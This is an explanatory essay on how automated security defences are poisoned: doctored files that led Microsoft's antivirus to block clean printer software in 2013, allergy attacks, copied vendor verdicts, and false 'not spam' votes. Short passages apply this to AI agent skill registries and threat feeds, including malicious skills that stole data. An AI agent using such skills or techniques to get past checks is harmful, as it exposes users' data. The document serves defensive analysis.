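Engineers are also working on ways to verify a reporter's software. The IETF, which sets internet standards, describes remote attestation as a way for a machine to produce verifiable evidence of its own state, for instance that nobody has tampered with its programs. Its draft standard *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026) would let a machine present such evidence when it connects to another. A feed could use this to refuse reports from altered agents. It would not have helped Tor, because the sensors there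 were working properly and accurately recorded what reached them.

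## Crafted files that lead automated analysis to block clean software

Antivirus companies receive far more files than people could examine, so software analyses most of them. Someone who understands that software can build a file to mislead it. In March 2013 someone did this to Microsoft, whose systems classed a batch of doctored files as malware and automatically produced detection rules that also matched legitimate programs on customers' computers.

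### How antivirus firms turn samples into rules

An antivirus program recognises known malware with detection rules called signatures. The simplest rule is a hash of a whole malicious file. It hardly ever matches a harmless file, but it normally matches only one malicious file. A pattern rule looks for a sequence of bytes inside a file. One pattern can match many variants, including some that nobody has seen yet, but it will also match any harmless program that contains the same bytes.

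Engineers traditionally wrote pattern rules by hand, but by the late 2000s they could not keep up with new malware. Symantec saw more than a million distinct malicious programs in 2008, more than in all earlier years combined, according to Griffin, Schneider and colleagues in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*. WeLiveSecurity's *False Positive Fracas* (2009) reported that ESET, another antivirus company, was receiving over 100,000 unique samples a day by February 2009. In 2026 Kaspersky's products detected an average of 522,000 new malicious files a day, according to CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026). At ten minutes per file, an analyst could examine 48 in an eight-hour day, so Kaspersky would need almost 11,000 analysts to look at each file once.

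*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), the slides of a conference talk by Microsoft researchers Batchelder and Jia, describes how Microsoft turned file samples into detection rules at the time with little human involvement. The company collected samples from other antivirus firms and from customers, along with telemetry, the reports that installed copies of its antivirus send about the files they encounter. Software ran each sample, inspected its code and looked up other vendors' verdicts. A classifier combined the results with the file's reputation and decided whether the file was malicious and which malware family it belonged to. Another program then chose the best-fitting rule. Microsoft checked its rules against large lists of clean files and, after release, watched the telemetry for false positives.

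The hardest part is choosing a pattern that no harmless program contains. Hancock, an experimental Symantec system, took 48-byte sequences from malware and used a large collection of legitimate software to estimate how likely each was to occur in a harmless program. It discarded likely sequences, along with any that came from libraries, the ready-made code that many programmers reuse. It also discarded sequences found in malware files that otherwise had little in common, since these probably came from a library. Griffin and colleagues report a false positive rate below 0.1%. An earlier system that Symantec had bought from IBM produced many false positives. Symantec's engineers thought it had worked for IBM because IBM's customers were mainly companies, whose software is easier to collect than the wide variety on home computers.

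These precautions are mainly designed to prevent accidents. They work well as long as the malware's author doesn't care whether the resulting rule also matches clean software.

### The wrong detections of March 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's automated systems issued three incorrect detections that affected hundreds of thousands of customers. The company corrected the errors and released fixes within eight hours, according to the abstract of a talk by Jia and Batchelder (2013). When they investigated, they found that hundreds of doctored clean files had entered the company's systems the day before the detections.

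In 2015, Dennis Batchelder described to Reuters what was apparently the same incident. Many customers had called to complain that Microsoft's antivirus had quarantined printer software. Batchelder took about six hours to find out why. Someone had put bad code into a legitimate printer file, and the genuine file looked so much like the altered one that the antivirus quarantined both.

According to the slides, Microsoft's automation classified the doctored files as disguised malware, then drew its pattern from a part of the file that was still the original, harmless code. The resulting rule matched both the doctored copy, which Microsoft had never seen on a customer's computer, and the genuine file, which many customers had. Calling the doctored copy malicious was arguably reasonable, and blocking it by its hash would have harmed nobody, but turning that verdict into a broader rule caused the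 damage.

Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April. Someone had submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal, which passes samples on to antivirus companies. Many of those companies shared the files further and added their own detections.

Microsoft was one of several victims. In November 2012 Kaspersky's products had wrongly flagged popular programs, including the games service Steam, Mail.ru's game centre and the Chinese messaging program QQ. Staff at Avast, which makes free antivirus software, found doctored network drivers in many language versions. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees accused the company of sabotaging rivals this way, which it denies.

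### Junk files and an independent test

A second wave of about 2,000 junk files began on 29 April 2013 and was still going on when Batchelder and Jia gave their talk in October. Like the earlier files, these had never turned up on a real customer's computer. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the sender was now looking for weaknesses in the rules themselves.

Some of Microsoft's automatic rules identified a file partly by its CRC, a short checksum meant to catch accidental errors in data. Two different files can have the same CRC, and nothing in the checksum stops someone from making them match on purpose. The rule for one junk file also matched VisualBoyAdvance, a program for playing handheld console games on a computer. Batchelder and Jia described this wave's outcome as "almost" a false positive, so it probably did customers no harm.

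The total number of doctored files is uncertain. The two waves total about 2,300, but *Weaponized Antivirus* (2013), by a journalist who heard Batchelder speak, reported that about 10,000 "poisoned" files a month were reaching Microsoft through sample sharing. The larger figure may include files from other attacks, or repeat copies, since companies kept passing the same files around.

Two of the crafted files also ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Andreas Marx of AV-Test traced their route from antivirus vendors to aggregators, which share samples with testers and other vendors. Testers curate what they receive but ultimately trust the vendors that supplied it. A product that correctly ignores a useless file can therefore lose marks for missing it, which gives its maker a reason to add a detection. That detection makes the file look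 more dangerous to everyone else.

Batchelder and Jia also looked for signs that someone had already used these weaknesses against a particular program. They searched the previous three months for false positives that might have been trial runs and found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive. They checked telemetry arriving through Tor for false reports and found nothing. This is only weak evidence that no such attack took place. Antivirus programs make mistakes for many reasons, and companies often catch them after a few customers complain, so a small deliberate attack could easily pass for an ordinary error.

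### Allergy attacks in the laboratory

Seven years earlier, *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) had demonstrated a very similar attack on systems that block worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. Because worms can spread too fast for people to respond, researchers had built systems that collect suspicious network traffic, find what it has in common, and block everything that matches. In an allergy attack, someone induces such a system to write a rule that matches normal traffic, so the network's own defences block a legitimate service.

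The full paper appeared in *Recent Advances in Intrusion Detection* (2006), edited by Zamboni and Kruegel. Chung and Mok tested one system, Autograph, by trying to make it block requests for three university web pages. They made the task harder by first adding those requests to Autograph's list of traffic that it must not turn into rules. They still succeeded in at least eight of ten rounds at every workable setting. The test used recorded traffic without the background noise of the real internet, but they expected a larger attack to overcome that noise. They also analysed eight other systems without testing them and concluded that most had the same weakness.

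Chung and Mok believed that the root cause was "semantic-free" rule generation, in which systems built rules from whatever the suspicious samples shared without checking whether that part was harmful. Attacks were even easier when a system used one property to judge traffic suspicious and an unrelated one to block it. Microsoft's 2013 mistake involved both problems. The inserted material made the printer file look malicious, but the rule matched the file's original code.

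Vigilante, the system Chung and Mok judged safe, waits until an attack begins to take over a program, replays the attack in isolation, and works out what the input must contain for the takeover to succeed. It then blocks only inputs that meet those conditions. An ordinary page request doesn't meet them, so an attacker cannot get it blocked. Chung and Mok based their judgment on the system's design and did not test it. The method is hard to apply to most malicious files, because a program that steals passwords may use only the functions that legitimate programs use to open files and send data.

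A simpler defence is to test each new rule against a collection of legitimate traffic or software. Chung and Mok considered this impractical, partly because of the memory and time required. That objection is weaker now, since within a few years the Hancock team had an index of 32 gigabytes of legitimate software that could check 100 byte sequences a second. Chung and Mok also objected that a rule can pass the test and later match new legitimate traffic or software, which is still true.

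In November 2012, Kaspersky wrongly flagged the Steam, Mail.ru and QQ programs as malicious. For several months, its laboratory had received slightly altered copies of these programs and stored them as malicious. According to *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (Kaspersky, 2015), the false positives began only when the real owners released new versions, which resembled the stored samples. No collection of clean files could have contained those versions when the samples arrived, whether or not the attacker planned it that way.

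### What Microsoft changed

Batchelder and Jia listed several changes, the first of which was to detect altered clean files automatically so that the system no longer mistook them for disguised malware. They did not report how many it caught.

The second change limited the damage if a doctored file was still judged malicious. For such files, Microsoft would use only static rules, which identify a specific file, and no longer write the broader "proactive" rules meant to catch variants. This addresses the March error, in which a broad rule matched the original code. It reduces protection only slightly, since nobody was using the doctored files. Feeds for AI agents involve a similar choice between blocking one exact file and blocking a name or pattern that also covers later versions.

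Static rules also had a weakness, their reliance on the CRC, so the third change required a match on SHA-1, a much longer hash. It is practical to build a junk file with the same CRC as someone else's existing program, but not one with the same SHA-1. Without this change, the second change would have increased reliance on a type of rule that the sender of the junk files was already probing.

The fourth change was to monitor telemetry for anomalies. Microsoft used telemetry to judge how common a file was and how long it had been around, and false reports could distort both measures. The team had found no such attack, so it had no real example to test the monitoring on.

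The last two changes concerned trust between companies. Microsoft wanted those who share samples to attest where they had got them, because a made-up file could circulate as if it had come from a victim's computer. This attestation depended on other companies' cooperation and lacked the cryptographic proof that SEAL now requires for phishing reports. Origins matter even when every sample is correctly labelled. In another paper in the 2006 volume, James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song showed that an attacker who writes the malicious samples can still mislead a learning system. One remedy they suggested was to train on samples that did not come from a malicious source.

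Microsoft also changed its automation to stop counting other vendors' detections as evidence against a file. Previously, a file could look more dangerous each time another company began detecting it, even if that company had done no analysis of its own.

### Evidence that the defences worked

Microsoft published no before-and-after figures for any of these changes. The case for the two rule changes is still strong, because a static rule with a strong hash cannot match a different file through a shared code fragment or a weak checksum. The detection of altered files and the telemetry monitoring may have worked well, but there are no public measurements of either. Microsoft was able to end credit for other vendors' detections on its own, but the effect of that change is also unmeasured.

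The request for attestation is the least certain, since nothing shows how many companies complied. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that leading vendors met privately at the same Berlin conference in October 2013 to work out an action plan. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, later wrote that a closed-door industry meeting that year had led to no breakthrough.

Other companies' experience offers some support for technical filters. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, told Reuters that waves of bad samples arrived about four times a year for roughly four years, and stopped after AVG introduced special filters and improved its detection engine. The last wave came in early 2013. Filters can stop bad samples from doing damage, but they don't obviously stop anyone from sending them, so the sender may have lost interest in AVG. Kaspersky's account is a little more informative because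 the company kept receiving doctored files through 2013, after it had changed its detection algorithms following the November 2012 errors. Eugene Kaspersky mentions no further false positives from those files. By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false positives were much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted competitors' verdicts so readily.

In February 2015, VirusTotal began marking files that large software developers had identified as their own. If an antivirus product flagged one, VirusTotal alerted the product's vendor and tagged the file when distributing it to other vendors, so that they could avoid copying the mistaken detection. After one week, with Microsoft as the only participating developer, VirusTotal (2015) reported that vendors had fixed over 6,000 false positives.

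The figure shows how many mistakes remained even for software from one of the world's best-known companies. Most of those errors were probably accidents, so the figure doesn't show how well the list would withstand an attack. A list of this kind would help with a case like the printer file if the manufacturer had registered the genuine version, but less with a new release that the developer had not yet registered. VirusTotal also invited only "very large" software companies to contribute, so the author of a small program would still have depended on antivirus vendors to get their rules right.

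## Copied verdicts that look like independent agreement

After the 2013 attack with doctored files, Microsoft stopped treating other vendors' detections as evidence against a file. Agreement among fourteen companies is more reliable than one company's verdict only if they examined the file separately. If thirteen of them copied the first, all fourteen detections rest on one analysis, and a mistake in it affects the customers of all fourteen companies.

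Checks for AI agents also rely on agreement. ClawHub looks up skills in VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus engines, and MoltThreats requires more than one observer.

### How much fourteen votes are worth

Suppose each of two vendors wrongly flags one clean file in a hundred. If they work independently, they will both flag the same clean file only about once in 10,000 clean files, so when both flag a file, a mistake is unlikely. If the second vendor copies the first, both will wrongly flag the same one clean file in a hundred, and the second detection adds no evidence.

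Most real cases lie in between. Statisticians describe them with a correlation, r, which is 0 if one vendor's mistakes are unrelated to the other's and 1 if the two always make the same mistakes. With r = 0.5, these two vendors would both flag about one clean file in 200.

For n vendors, the effective number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two of them. With 14 vendors and r = 0.5, the bottom line is 1 + 13 × 0.5 = 7.5, and 14 / 7.5 is about 1.9. The 14 vendors are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

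The formula comes from the variance of the average vote. If a vote counts as 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "clean", and a single vote has variance v, then the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. If n votes have pairwise correlation r, they tend to err in the same direction, which raises the variance of their average to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

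| Correlation between votes | 2 vendors | 14 vendors | 72 vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many vendors join. Even a modest correlation therefore greatly reduces the effective number for a large panel, as the row for 0.1 shows.

It is important to measure r on files whose true status is known, because competent vendors agree about most files by being right, and that agreement is no reason to discount their votes. The formula also assumes that every pair of vendors is equally correlated, but in practice a few vendors lead and others follow. None of the tests described below measured r, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

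### Fake detections that other vendors copied

The best-known demonstration of copying came from Kaspersky. In *On the way to better testing*, the company credits the idea to a German computer magazine, which had created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 harmless files and added fake detections for ten of them. Over the next few days it uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Magnus Kalkuhl, a senior analyst at Kaspersky, presented the result to journalists in Moscow in January 2010.

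The other ten files were the control. If vendors had flagged the first ten only because their own software found them suspicious, they should have flagged some of the others too. Kaspersky's account doesn't give the result for those files. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015) quoted a 2012 forum post, supposedly by Eugene Kaspersky, about what seems to be the same test or the magazine's. According to that post, nobody flagged the unmarked files. Copying would produce this result, but a forum post quoted in a blog comment is a weak source.

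ESET, a rival whose product had not flagged any of the files, thought Kaspersky had overstated the result. In *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), ESET pointed out that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one had marked them only as "suspicious", and only in its online scanner, which ESET considered defensible for a short time. Some products may have flagged the files because of aggressive heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what malware tends to look like. Kaspersky accepted that heuristics probably explained some detections but maintained that copying had clearly influenced others.

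ESET also noticed that at least two products seemed to have begun flagging a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. It wondered whether a vendor had responded to the fake detections by writing a rule that matched the compiler's output. If so, the false verdicts had spread to software that nobody had submitted.

Kaspersky blamed product reviews for the copying. Reviewers scanned hundreds of thousands of files, far more than they could check, and relied on existing detections to decide which were malicious. ESET knew of a much smaller test that counted a file as valid malware if four or more scanners detected it. Vendors therefore had a reason to copy even mistaken detections, such as those of the junk files that later reached AV-Test. ESET thought the real problem was that people weren't validating samples, and that new test methods wouldn't fix this.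 The two companies soon published a joint statement, Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, in which they agreed that scanning a file with many products is a useful way to start an analysis but is misleading if it replaces one.

Kaspersky had the same problem. In March 2010, the antivirus company Panda released a harmless file that customers could use to check whether their software was reaching Panda's servers. Panda flagged the file deliberately, and at first no other vendor did. Kaspersky's product later flagged it too, according to Panda Security's *Automated false positives*. Panda Security added in an update that Kaspersky had removed the detection by 3 June.

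Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test at least three years earlier. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two clean files that it had slightly modified, and told the laboratory they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files at first, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web had never flagged the files, so the first seven detections were other vendors' mistakes.

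Sharov concluded that many products follow the leaders. The increase fits that explanation, but the slower vendors also had a week to make the same mistake independently, and Dr.Web tested only two files. Kaspersky's test is stronger evidence of copying because Kaspersky created the false verdict itself and could watch other vendors adopt it. Neither test shows how often vendors copied verdicts on ordinary files, and both companies had a commercial interest in embarrassing their competitors.

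### The accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters published *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), in which two former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had gone much further than a demonstration. They said it had secretly tricked rivals' products into flagging important clean files for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They also said Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller companies that he believed were copying his software. By their account, the company stepped up the sabotage when its public complaints in 2010 changed little.

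Both sources were anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the doctored printer file that fooled Microsoft in 2013.

Kaspersky Lab denied ever running a secret campaign to cause false positives at competitors and called such actions unethical, dishonest and illegal. It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment with useless files that could not have disrupted anyone's computer. Eugene Kaspersky dismissed the story as nonsense and pointed out that his company had been a victim in 2012.

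Reuters followed up two weeks later with emails from 2009 that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. In one, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, he wrote of AVG that he wanted "to smack them with their falses". In another, he described an earlier operation against a Chinese competitor as a success. An anonymous Chinese expert who had worked with both companies said the competitor had copied Kaspersky's detections, and claimed that Kaspersky had started faking some of them so that the copies would cause trouble for the competitor's customers. A former Kaspersky employee identified the competitor as Jiangmin, whose general manager declined to comment.

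The emails do not confirm that anyone attacked AVG. Kaspersky (2015) replied that they "may not be legitimate" and came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda. If genuine, they are evidence of hostile intent in 2009, but they do not show who sent the doctored files in 2012 and 2013.

Other people in the industry had different suspects. According to Kaspersky, some vendors at their private meeting in 2013 thought another antivirus company might be responsible, while others suspected a powerful attacker adjusting malware to avoid detection. Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected well-equipped malware writers having fun at the industry's expense. A columnist in ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* doubted the accusation but acknowledged there was no proof either way. Nobody has identified the culprit. Dennis Batchelder of Microsoft had told his staff not to try, because he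 thought the urgent problem was that the whole industry's systems were based on trust.

The allegation about China and the attack on Microsoft involve different weaknesses. A company that fakes its own detections can harm only those who copy them, so a vendor that analyses every file itself is safe. The doctored printer file, however, also fooled Microsoft's own analysis. Refusing to copy verdicts therefore protects a vendor from other companies' false detections, but a doctored file can still fool its own analysis.

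### A harmless program followed through 30 vendors

The 2010 experiments showed only the final number of detections. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have since traced how files move between security companies. For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, presented in February 2026, Galloway, Chang and colleagues submitted harmless programs to 30 antivirus companies, threat-intelligence platforms and sandbox services, which run suspicious files in isolation to see what they do.

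The programs imitated a keylogger, malware that records what someone types, but they didn't store or send any keystrokes. Each time one ran, it contacted a web address unique to that run and left behind a new copy of itself. The address also recorded the earlier runs in the chain. If one vendor ran the original and another ran the copy left behind, the researchers knew the file had passed from the first vendor to the second.

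Twenty of the 30 vendors analysed the program they received, almost always starting within half an hour. Only five shared what they found. Four central vendors collected and redistributed much of the material. Files submitted to one threat-intelligence platform reached 37 other organisations or groups of machines. Galloway and colleagues reported in a conference presentation of the study that five of nine antivirus companies had received files from the platforms, while only one had passed any on.

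A vendor that receives a file can run it and reach its own verdict. But vendors shared domain names far more often than files, and in some cases the researchers saw 20 times as many lookups of a domain as runs of the program that had contacted it. A vendor that has only the domain name cannot repeat the analysis that made the domain suspicious. It can visit the domain or rely on whoever reported it.

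Files also circulated among vendors in loops. One vendor would run the program and share the copy that the run produced, a second would run that copy, and the first would then receive a third-generation copy. About half of all runs took place more than three days after submission, mostly because vendors kept sending copies to the central vendors. An outside observer could easily mistake this activity from a single submission for a growing number of separate sightings.

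Galloway and colleagues warn that vendors who reshare labels can create an "illusion of consensus", and advise researchers to allow for this when deciding how many detections to require. Their experiment shows that the channels for copying exist and that much of the traffic passes through a few companies. It doesn't show how often a vendor adopts someone else's verdict without checking it, because the team could see which files and domains had arrived but not how each company reached its verdict.

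### One list can outweigh the count

The researchers also tracked the nine domains they had registered for the programs, one for each kind of vendor in each of three experiments. All nine were eventually blocked or suspended. DNS services, which translate domain names into network addresses, blocked four of them after one hour to two days. Two appeared on free public blocklists within an hour. The registrar suspended six after 8 to 11 days, which made them unreachable for everyone.

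Galloway and colleagues found no significant link between the number of detections a domain had and whether it was blocked or suspended, as would be expected if vendors' votes drove these decisions. On average, about 27 engines on VirusTotal flagged the program, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted and one flagged the domain. The address with the most detections, five, belonged to a domain that the registrar never suspended, while three domains whose addresses had a single detection each were suspended within nine days.

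Nine domains are too few to rule out a moderate effect, especially since all nine were blocked in some way, leaving no unblocked domain for comparison. But the researchers could trace the whole decision in one case. The registrar said publicly that it had suspended the domain because of one particular blocklist, even though dozens of other vendors had expressed doubts or given no verdict. That blocklist also contained the hash of a later-generation copy, so its maintainer had probably found the domain by analysing that copy.

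A harmless program can therefore start a chain of decisions that ends in the loss of a domain, even though nobody has been attacked. This finding is relevant to wrongful blocking but doesn't measure how often it happens. The researchers built their programs to look malicious, and the domains were new and had no other visitors. Blocking a domain that an apparent keylogger contacts is a sensible precaution. The study gives no reason to think the same vendors would have blocked an established site run by a legitimate business. It also covered only vendors with free services, which may share more than paid ones do.

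### Agreement without copying

In one of the three experiments, Galloway and colleagues took WinRAR, a popular program for compressing files, and wrapped it in a packer, which is software that compresses or encrypts a program and restores it when it runs. Between 31 and 40 of 72 engines flagged the packed copy, depending on which vendor the researchers had submitted it to. Between 31 and 35 had flagged the imitation keylogger, which had no packer. Roughly half of the engines therefore flagged a harmless utility, which did no better than a program designed to look like malware.

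The engines probably reacted to the packer. Malware authors often use packers to hide their code, so an unusual packer is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but engines can't learn anything about the program inside from it. In the experiment with a packed keylogger, 85% of the antivirus companies and 57% of the sandbox services never ran the program inside. Once the keylogger was packed, VirusTotal labelled the file a "dropper" (a program that installs other malware) instead of a keylogger.

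These engines could all have reached the same wrong answer by applying the same rule of thumb, without copying each other. If vendors tend to make the same mistakes, r in the formula is high and their agreement is weaker evidence, whether they copy each other, buy the same detection software or have learned the same habits.

The packed file was not the version of WinRAR that its maker distributes, so these detections did not stop anyone from installing WinRAR. They do show the risk in the common shortcut of treating many detections as proof. A subscriber who did this would have blocked the file because of its 30 detections, even though a single analyst who unpacked it would have recognised WinRAR.

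AI agents could have a similar problem. Two agents built on the same language model may misread the same harmless instructions in the same way, even if they belong to different people and have never exchanged information. Ruling out Sybil accounts would not make their reports independent.

Clean verdicts should also be given less weight when they may not be independent. The MoltThreats skill received 66 clean ratings, but engines that rely on virus signatures can all miss harmful instructions written in plain language.

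### Vendors that rarely see the same threat

*The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) compared published reports about attackers and found that different vendors' reports shared little, which suggests that copying is not common everywhere. The researchers collected 13,308 reports from two decades and used a language model to extract who had attacked whom, along with any indicators. Removing duplicates left 12,723 records from 1,626 publishers, including government agencies and news sites as well as security companies.

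Despite its title, the paper found that any two vendors typically overlapped very little. They tended to follow different attackers, and when they followed the same one, they reported different details. The 50 most productive publishers wrote 57.8% of the reports, while about 88% of publishers each covered fewer than ten attackers, countries and industries. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites earlier research by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to two leading paid vendors and also found only 2.5 to 4.0% overlap in the vendors' coverage of the attackers they tracked.

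This doesn't contradict the experiments with antivirus engines. Suarez-Roman and colleagues studied analysts' reports on attack campaigns, whereas an antivirus engine gives a quick verdict on whatever file it receives. Their study did not measure copying, and low overlap doesn't prove that the reports that do agree are independent.

Requiring several sources for each indicator is a problem when vendors mostly see different activity, because a true threat will often be reported by only one of them. A rule that both paid services must report an indicator would have discarded nearly all of their indicators. Such a rule would let attacks through. It would also favour the entries that are easiest to copy, since a widely circulated mistake can gain a second source more quickly than a true report from a specialist.

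### Why vendors share verdicts anyway

The low overlap is also the best argument for sharing, because each vendor knows things the others don't and none can analyse every new file alone.

Some readers of KrebsOnSecurity made this case against Sharov. Kurt Wismer argued that companies that really work together divide the labour, each classifying different samples, and that if they all have to repeat each other's analysis, they are working separately. He also thought that, of all a vendor's sources, files already classified by expert colleagues were the least likely to contain mistakes. Another commenter, Robert, argued that a vendor can either accept other companies' results and concentrate on files that are new to everyone, or let more malware reach its customers while it catches up.

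A third commenter, Jarrad, disagreed with them from the customer's point of view. A faulty detection could disrupt a company's whole network, and Jarrad would be angry to learn that the antivirus vendor had never confirmed it. Wismer conceded that attacks on the industry had forced companies to trust each other's classifications less.

The Georgia Tech experiment supports both sides of this argument. Sharing allowed some domains to be blocked within an hour, and when one antivirus company waited about two days before passing a file to a central vendor, later blocking was delayed too. Sharing also improved the analysis. Few vendors examined the files that a program left behind, but because vendors passed those files around, someone usually did. A vendor that ignored all outside information would be slower and miss more.

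The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a vendor can act on a borrowed verdict without presenting it as its own. It could block the file temporarily, record the verdict's source, and run its own analysis afterwards. Anyone counting detections could then count the original and its copies as one. If the first vendor discovered a mistake, the others would also know which of their entries to reconsider. Galloway and colleagues recommend that vendors include information about origins when they label threats, but VirusTotal still shows the 72 engines in their WinRAR test as 72 separate verdicts.

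## False votes and rankings that clear malicious items

Most of the false verdicts described so far flagged harmless items. Malicious emails, websites and skills can also be wrongly cleared, often because of evidence in their favour. Mail providers let users move messages out of the spam folder, phishing lists let volunteers vote that a reported site is legitimate, and some security products trust any domain that enough people visit. These features help correct wrongful blocks, but attackers can also use them to make their own material look safe.

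### Why wrongful clearing goes unnoticed

A maintainer who relies on complaints will underestimate how often a filter lets malicious items through. Microsoft learned of its mistake in March 2013 because customers called to complain about their printers, but a missed phishing email rarely prompts a complaint. A recipient who falls for the email thinks it is genuine, at least for a while, and one who recognizes it as phishing usually just deletes it. The sender knows that the filter failed but benefits from keeping quiet.

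ClawHub also failed to block five malicious skills, found by researchers at Unit 42, despite its scanning. Two stole information from Macs, and two others used agents for their authors' financial gain. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. To find out how often a check wrongly clears items, someone has to re-examine items that passed, as Unit 42 did.

False "safe" votes can also come from honest users, because phishing emails are designed to fool the same people who vote on them. SpamOrHam, a project of the mid-2000s, asked members of the public to judge whether emails were spam. According to Virus Bulletin (2006), many voters thought a fraudulent PayPal message was legitimate, while several mistook a real marketing email from US Airways for spam.

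### "Not spam" votes from hijacked accounts

Large webmail services train their spam filters partly on messages that users have labelled as spam or not spam (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009, *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*). Most users label very few messages, so the filter has to pool everyone's labels. It learns what the labelled messages have in common and applies this to new mail, so one person's vote affects what other people receive.

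Suppose a spam campaign reaches 10,000 inboxes. Sixty recipients mark the message as spam, and five mark it as legitimate by mistake, so 92% of the votes are against it. If the spammer controls 200 of the receiving accounts and has them all vote "not spam", that share falls to 23%. A real filter uses much more than this percentage, but the false votes push it in the same direction.

Spammers were already casting false votes when *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) named the practice vote gaming. They used bots to control large numbers of hacked webmail accounts. The bots sent spam from these accounts and also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in them. These votes taught the filter to treat spam as legitimate, so the spammers' servers could keep sending for longer.

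Ramachandran and colleagues studied four months of votes from a large webmail provider. They found that existing detection methods could not catch vote gaming, and developed a new method that clusters accounts that behave alike. A single "not spam" vote is almost no evidence of gaming, because honest users cast them too. But a spammer needs many accounts to support the same mail, and unrelated people have little reason to do that repeatedly. A group of accounts can therefore look suspicious even if each one looks normal.

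The method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. It was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods designed to find hijacked accounts that send spam. The results are strong evidence of large-scale vote gaming because they come from real votes. They don't measure how much less spam reached people once the provider could discard the false votes.

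Even a low false positive rate can affect many people. If the term has its normal meaning, the share of honest accounts that a method wrongly flags, then at a rate of 0.17% a provider with 100 million honest voters would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. Ignoring a flagged account's votes would therefore be safer than closing the account, because the owner would hardly notice.

Hijacked accounts also get around a common defence against Sybil accounts. A real person opened each one, so requiring a human to register, as MoltThreats does, would not keep them out. PromptIntel warns that anyone who obtains an agent's key can impersonate that agent. Generating a new key cancels the old one immediately, but the owner first has to realise that someone else has the old key.

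### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

Google was still seeing false "not spam" reports several years later. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as legitimate. Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter this way. Bursztein calls the technique model skewing, because the false reports shift the boundary the filter has learned between good and bad mail.

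These were real attacks, but Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts took part or whether any attempt let more spam through. He recommends three precautions but gives no figures for how well they work.

The first defence is to stop a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A provider can cap the number of reports it uses from each user, or give each further report less weight. For example, if a user's first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, a thousand reports from that user add up to about 7.5. This works well against a few very busy accounts, but much less well against a thousand accounts that each vote once. Bursztein notes that rate limits have generally encouraged attackers to acquire fake accounts and hijacked computers.

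The second precaution is to compare each newly trained filter with the previous one before relying on it. The provider can run both on the same mail and examine the messages on which they disagree. If the new filter passes a lot of mail that the old one stopped, somebody should find out why, though the new filter may just have corrected an old mistake.

The third is to keep a "golden dataset", a curated collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new version of the filter must classify correctly before launch. Antivirus companies' clean-file collections can reveal only wrongful blocking. A golden dataset also contains attacks, so it can reveal that a filter has learned to clear malicious messages, but only those that resemble something in the collection.

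The last two precautions have an advantage over Ramachandran and colleagues' method because they check for the damage and don't require identifying dishonest voters. They also suit Gmail's design, which combines a sender reputation system with several classifiers, so manipulating one component doesn't decide the outcome.

Bursztein also describes people using feedback to harm legitimate content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down in the app stores. He advises never penalizing content based on feedback without first checking that the feedback is authentic and combining it with other evidence. The same rule makes sense for clearing an item, where a mistake is less likely to be noticed.

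### How PhishTank's volunteers voted

Votes decided the outcome on PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, whereas in Gmail they are one influence among several. Anyone could register, report a suspicious web address, and vote on whether other people's reports were correct. PhishTank published a report as a confirmed entry only after several users had voted. It hid the running tally from each user until that user had voted, so that early votes would not sway later ones.

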